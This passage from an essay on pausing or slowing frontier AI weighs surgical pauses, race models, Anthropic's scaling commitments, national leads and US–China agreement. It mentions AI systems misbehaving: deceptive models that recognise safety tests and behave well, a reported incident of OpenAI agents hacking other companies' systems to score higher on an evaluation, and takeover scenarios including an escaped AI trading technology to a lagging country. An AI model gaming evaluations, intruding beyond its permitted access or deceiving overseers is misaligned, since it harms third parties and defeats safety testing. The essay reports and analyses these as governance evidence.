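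Bostrom suggests this could happen if people conclude that the early pause was pointless and become less willing to agree to another. Campaigners expect the opposite because they think political influence grows with success, much as a president who wins one vote in Congress finds the next one easier. They also think people will call for a pause after a frightening incident only if they already know the idea. Both accounts are plausible, and a shift of six points in either direction would be hard to predict.

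The late option is called a surgical pause. Scott Alexander (2023) used the term in *Pause For Thought*, his account of a debate about pausing among people who were worried about AI. A surgical pause would start just before AI became dangerous, when alignment researchers would have the most advanced systems to experiment on. It would last almost as long as the lead over less careful rivals, so if a rival were two years behind, the pause would last a little under two years.

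Some participants doubted that a pause would stay short. Matthew Barnett pointed to supposedly temporary moratoria that became permanent, such as the ban on nuclear tests above ground. Alexander took that worry seriously because he expected a future without AI to be grim. He put the chance of catastrophe or social collapse within a century at over 50 per cent, compared with about 20 per cent for AI destroying the world. Spread evenly, the first risk would be about 0.7 points a year. But he expected those dangers to take generations to build up, so a delay of a year or two would add less risk than that.

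### Whether anyone could time it

The obvious weakness of a surgical pause, as Alexander acknowledged, is that nobody may know when dangerous AI is close or how large the lead is. An intelligence explosion would make mistakes about either more serious. If governments take six months to respond, software efficiency will less than double in that time at a rate of one doubling every eight months, but will grow 64-fold at one doubling a month.

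Bostrom suggests choosing a policy instead of a date, so that developers launch sooner if a system passes safety tests and wait longer if it fails. In his model, the chance of failing a test equals the risk of catastrophe. A system with a 10 per cent risk passes 90 per cent of the time and one with a 20 per cent risk passes 80 per cent of the time, so a single pass does little to distinguish them. Real tests could be even less informative, because a deceptive system might recognise them and behave well.

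Deception is also a problem for Shulman's hope that evidence will bring political support. He compared AI with climate change, where scientists reached a firm consensus over decades and governments slowly acted on it. An intelligence explosion would leave much less time. He told Patel that the most valuable evidence would be proof that a real model planned to take over if it got the chance. Each government would then want to slow down and have reason to believe that the others did too. But the agreement could weaken as safeguards improved, because people tend to treat a risk of 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent as zero.

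A pause is also dangerous because it leaves unused computing power. If developers stop training large models but keep buying chips, they can make one big jump when the pause ends, and lose the chance to learn from the steps in between. At the rates Shulman quoted in 2023, six months of growing budgets and better chips would have multiplied the computing power for a training run by about 2.4. A late pause has the same problem, and automated researchers would be ready to use the extra chips. Slowing down instead of stopping would help a little, since the chips could run alignment experiments in the meantime. But the chips would still be there afterwards, so developers would also have to limit the growth of computing power or return to full speed gradually.

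Money may be the hardest obstacle to a late pause. Michael Dickens (2026) argues in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* that AI able to do most jobs would be so profitable that companies and their lobbyists would fight any pause. AI that can help with safety work can also help make AI more capable, and it will probably be better at improving capabilities because those gains are easier to measure. Governments would also struggle to catch anyone who broke the rules if one person in a garage could do research that once took a team of experts. Dickens doubts that a company would judge the risk rationally when pausing means a certain loss and continuing means only a possible catastrophe.

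These are good reasons to doubt that slowing down gets politically easier with time, though Dickens himself offers a counterargument. The public already dislikes AI, and if it starts taking people's jobs, their anger might outweigh the profits. He hopes it would, but doesn't think this is a reason to wait.

He also notes that, by the time governments have the support and rules they need for a pause, pausing "as soon as possible" may already mean pausing at human-level AI. Shulman said "not necessarily right now" in 2023, and by METR's central estimate Anthropic has since passed his starting threshold. If governments began negotiating a pause now, it could easily take effect at a point Shulman would call late.

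## Whether a company, country or coalition could use its lead

Slowing down late does little good if a less careful rival then takes the lead. Shulman thought this danger depended on who was racing. He expected companies a few months apart to take risks, a country a year or two ahead to have room for caution, and rival powers to cooperate if they had good evidence of a shared danger.

### Companies a few months apart

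Shulman told Patel that companies within months of each other face a dilemma. A company that declines to take a risk gives up a chance to make a lot of money and be the first to build AGI, but it makes the world little safer, because a competitor will probably take a similar risk. He therefore thought it extremely important for governments to step in. For example, the US and its allies could forbid training runs much larger than earlier ones without a government safety inspection.

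Common rules could still be too weak. Officials might use the threat of future competition to justify lower standards, and they would have to judge disputes between experts. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely about the danger, while Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with him, dismissed it. Shulman feared that officials who cared only about outpacing foreign rivals would promote whichever expert told them to go as fast as possible.

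A rough calculation, which is not Shulman's, shows how little time a short lead gives a company to slow down. Suppose one company is six months ahead of another on the same path. If software efficiency doubles every eight months, the lead amounts to 0.75 of a doubling, or a factor of 1.7. If it doubles every month, as it might in an intelligence explosion, the same lead amounts to six doublings, or a factor of 64. The leader's advantage is much larger in the second case, but if it stops, the rival still catches up in six months.

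A leader that goes at half speed can still delay its progress by only six months before its rival draws level. If the rival continues at one doubling a month, it catches up after a year. By then the leader has made six more doublings, which would have taken six months at full speed. Copying shortens the lead. A rival that can copy three of the six doublings it is behind needs only three months for the rest, and one that steals the finished model catches up immediately.

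### A model of the race

Ten years before the interviews, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modelled how cautious a leader can be without losing the race to build AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the AI first. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures hostility. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

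Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ, so winning is worth slightly less than s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), where e is the level of hostility. The two values are equal when s = Δ/e, which is the highest safety the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake it. With a gap of 0.3 and the greatest hostility (e = 1), the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. If e is 0.5, the chance falls to 40 per cent.

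In the more hostile race, the leader spends exactly its lead on safety. In the less hostile one, it can spend twice its lead, because the runner-up would rather let a careful leader win than take the risks needed to overtake it. Making rivals less hostile can therefore be as useful as extending the lead.

The table applies the paper's formulas to the greatest hostility, with µ set at 2. (A team can then gain up to twice as much from skill as from dropping all its precautions.)

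| What each team knows | Chance of disaster with two teams | Chance of disaster with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams usually make the race closer, which leaves the leader less room for caution. Information about capability usually adds to the risk too, because teams that know they are weak, or that a rival is close behind, have more reason to cut corners. But if teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, more teams make a disaster less likely, because a weak team is less likely to win. And when hostility is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

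This doesn't necessarily conflict with Shulman's later hope that rivals would share evidence, because the harmful information in the model is about who is ahead. The model's teams already know exactly how dangerous it is to cut corners, whereas real governments and companies may not. Inspections are harder to reconcile with the model, because checking that a rival has slowed down may also reveal how close it is. The paper doesn't address how long a leader should wait, since in the model teams choose their safety level only once and delay doesn't make AI any safer.

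### What companies have promised

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July commits the company to delaying development and deployment as needed if it has built or is about to build a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. A model is highly capable if it could replace all the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or if it comes with a dramatic acceleration of progress. The delay lasts until Anthropic can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. The appendix containing this commitment doesn't cite Shulman, but its reasoning is similar to his.

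Anthropic's promise to delay is weakest when the race is close. It doesn't have to wait if it is unsure whether it is ahead, and the obligation ends if a rival catches up during a delay. Anthropic may be close to its threshold for dramatic acceleration, so whether it must slow down could soon depend on whether it has a significant lead. It has also promised to delay if all its competitors with such models can show strong safety measures and its own are worse.

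Earlier versions of the policy went further by committing Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, hoped such policies would create wide agreement that some conditions justify a pause. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), Karnofsky disclosed a financial interest in Anthropic through his wife, the company's president.

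Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026. One executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In the new policy, Anthropic warns that if careful developers pause alone, the least careful will set the pace, which was also Shulman's objection to voluntary pauses. The argument is reasonable, but the change also shows how easily a company can withdraw a promise to stop when keeping it would put the company at a disadvantage. Anthropic does say it would strongly consider pausing in situations its promises don't cover.

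In November, Anthropic slowed down somewhat on its own. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a 14-day wait before a new frontier model could help improve later ones. Michael Parekh (2026) reports in his newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* that the company also moved its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Johnson (2026) writes in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei may extend the six-week delay if he is not satisfied with safety progress by then. The company is also moving over 100 staff to safety work, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

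Some coverage, including *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), described the change as a pause in releasing models. The difference matters because a company that only holds back a release can keep using the model for its own research. Delaying pretraining and limiting the use of new models in research come closer to what Shulman had in mind.

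Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If a new model arrives every four months and work on the next one stops during the wait, 14 days would lengthen the cycle by about 12 per cent and 60 to 90 days by 50 to 75 per cent. If the cycle shrank to one month, even 14 days would lengthen it by almost half. A fixed wait therefore has more effect as progress speeds up. The effect would be smaller in practice, because people and older models could keep working, and companies might avoid the rule by presenting a new model as a minor update.

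Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news, according to Parekh. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but investors did not treat a six-week delay as a disaster.

Another question is whether the leading company should set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was in the lead and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. Amodei's answer is to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees and to put common rules into law. Evaluators can check whether a company keeps its promises, but making the decision more democratic would require legislation. Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

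### A country with a lead

Shulman told Patel that a country a year or two ahead could put off dangerous steps because it would still have "plenty of breathing room". He was talking about building robot armies, but the same reasoning applies to AI research. He expected that as others came close, fear of losing would push the leader to take risks it had so far avoided.

Countries that fall far behind may also become desperate. Shulman thought any major power left out of the industrial expansion would be helpless against one that had gone through it. An AI system that had escaped human control could offer such a country advanced technology in return for server farms and robots. Patel doubted that any government would be foolish enough to accept, but Shulman replied that each might fear another would accept first.

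In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei applied similar reasoning to AI development. He proposed using limits on chip exports to China to create a "security buffer". He believed well-enforced controls could give democracies a lead of one or two years, and that they could use part of it to learn how to examine the inner workings of AI models. He thought any slowdown would be essentially impossible if the US and China reached powerful AI at the same time. The essay's main text doesn't mention Shulman.

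Amodei has since come closer to Shulman's view on timing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the risks from them. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes how a much shorter lead might be used. A fictional American company finds signs that its best system is misaligned while a Chinese rival is about two months behind. In one ending, the company carries on and AI takes over. In the other, it shuts the system down and rebuilds from a weaker model whose reasoning people can follow, while the US government gives it its American competitors' computing power. That protects the lead but gives a few people enormous power.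 The story shows how such a plan could work but gives little reason to think that a few months would be enough.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, sorted the possibilities by political will in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025). In Plan A, a strong international agreement allows about ten years of slower progress. In Plan B, the US government protects the American lead, and developers can spend one to three years on safety. In Plan C, the leading company uses its own lead for safety work without much government help. In Plan D, the company is mostly unwilling to do this, and a small group of concerned employees does what it can. Plans A to C correspond closely to Shulman's three cases.

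The size of the current leads is hard to estimate. The US has about ten times as much computing power as China, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. In a 2026 paper on competition with China, Anthropic also described the democracies' lead in computing power as substantial. At the growth rates Shulman quoted in 2023, the computing power for a training run would rise tenfold in about 16 months. But those 16 months are a poor guide to the gap between models, because countries don't use all their chips for training and a rival can copy methods without matching the hardware.

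In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities count towards a lead, and why model quality should matter more than manufacturing, energy or alliances. Amodei believes the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

The gaps between American companies are no easier to measure, because the companies may not have released their best models. In September, Karpf judged Anthropic to be ahead, but Amodei wrote that AI was starting to speed up its own development across the industry. If the leading companies are only months apart, none of them can wait for long on its own.

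A slowdown by all the American companies might reduce the lead over China less than it seems. The Substack essay *America First* suggests that the slowdown would probably also hold back open models from other countries, because part of their progress may depend on American work. The essay describes this as speculation. If the speculation is right, the lead would last longer than in the six-month calculation above, where the rival keeps going at full speed.

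Trying to gain a lead can also speed up the race. Amodei accepts in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that being ahead "accelerates the field", but argues that a leader has more power to draw other companies towards good safety practices. He says a company that is behind can also do this, but less strongly. Mowshowitz replies that racing for both capability and safety is a bad bargain if even the best company's safety practices are inadequate.

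Countries face a security dilemma, in which one side's defensive steps look like aggression to the other. The EA Forum post *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticises Amodei for ignoring it. Export controls avoid part of the problem because they slow the rival instead of speeding up the leader, but China might still see them as an attempt to leave it defenceless.

A rival might also attack the leader's project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect countries to sabotage any project that threatens to give one of them control of superintelligence, first with cyberattacks and then, if necessary, with strikes on data centres. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. On this view, a large lead may not give the leader much time, because a rival has the strongest reason to attack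 while it still can. A leader might be safer if it slowed down openly and let others check than if it slowed down in secret, because rivals would assume a secretive leader was still racing.

### Agreement between rival powers

Shulman thought that all the major powers would want to stop AI from overthrowing their governments. But each might doubt the danger or expect the others to cheat, so he put a lot of weight on evidence that all of them could see.

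This idea got a partial test in July 2026. A group of OpenAI's agents attacked other companies' computer systems, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face, to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He later said developers might have to pace AI progress to give society time to prepare.

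That month, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, in case one became necessary (Fortune, 2026). Amodei gave the incident as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down. So evidence of danger brought competitors closer to agreement, as Shulman had hoped, even though it fell far short of proof that an AI system was planning a takeover. But that agreement was among people in the industry, and governments are harder to persuade.

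An agreement to slow down also has to hold even though each side is tempted to cheat. In a one-time prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does. Shulman pointed out that such an agreement can repeat the game many times, with each side watching the other and matching what it does. As an illustration, cheating might be worth as much to a government as three months of mutual restraint. If the other side would respond by ending the agreement, the government would gain by cheating only when less than three months of cooperation remained.

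A side that cheats on a slowdown risks losing future cooperation. It has more to lose if the intelligence explosion is spread over two years than if it lasts a few months, so a slowdown can help to sustain itself. But this works only if the other side discovers the cheating in time to respond. If software efficiency doubles every month, three months of undetected cheating would multiply it by eight, and it could then be too late to retaliate.

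Success in reducing the risk could also weaken the agreement, since Shulman expected people to round small risks down to zero. By the rough figures used earlier, which count only people alive today, removing a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction would justify about seven weeks of delay, so ignoring that risk would not be a large mistake, though ignoring a 1 per cent risk would be a much bigger one. The parties may also accept different levels of risk. If one is ready to resume at 5 per cent and the other only at 1 per cent, the less cautious party can end the slowdown for both.

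The US and China have taken only small steps towards such an agreement. Beall (2025) told a US House committee that nobody could win the race to superintelligence, only survive it. He wanted the US to out-compete China commercially and militarily, but to stay open to a narrow deal on superintelligence if both sides could verify it. In September 2026 the White House announced steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed this and wants further cooperation, but he would keep the export controls and still thinks a complete pause is neither feasible nor desirable. A hotline could help the two governments share evidence of danger, but it would not limit how fast either develops AI or let either check what the other is training.
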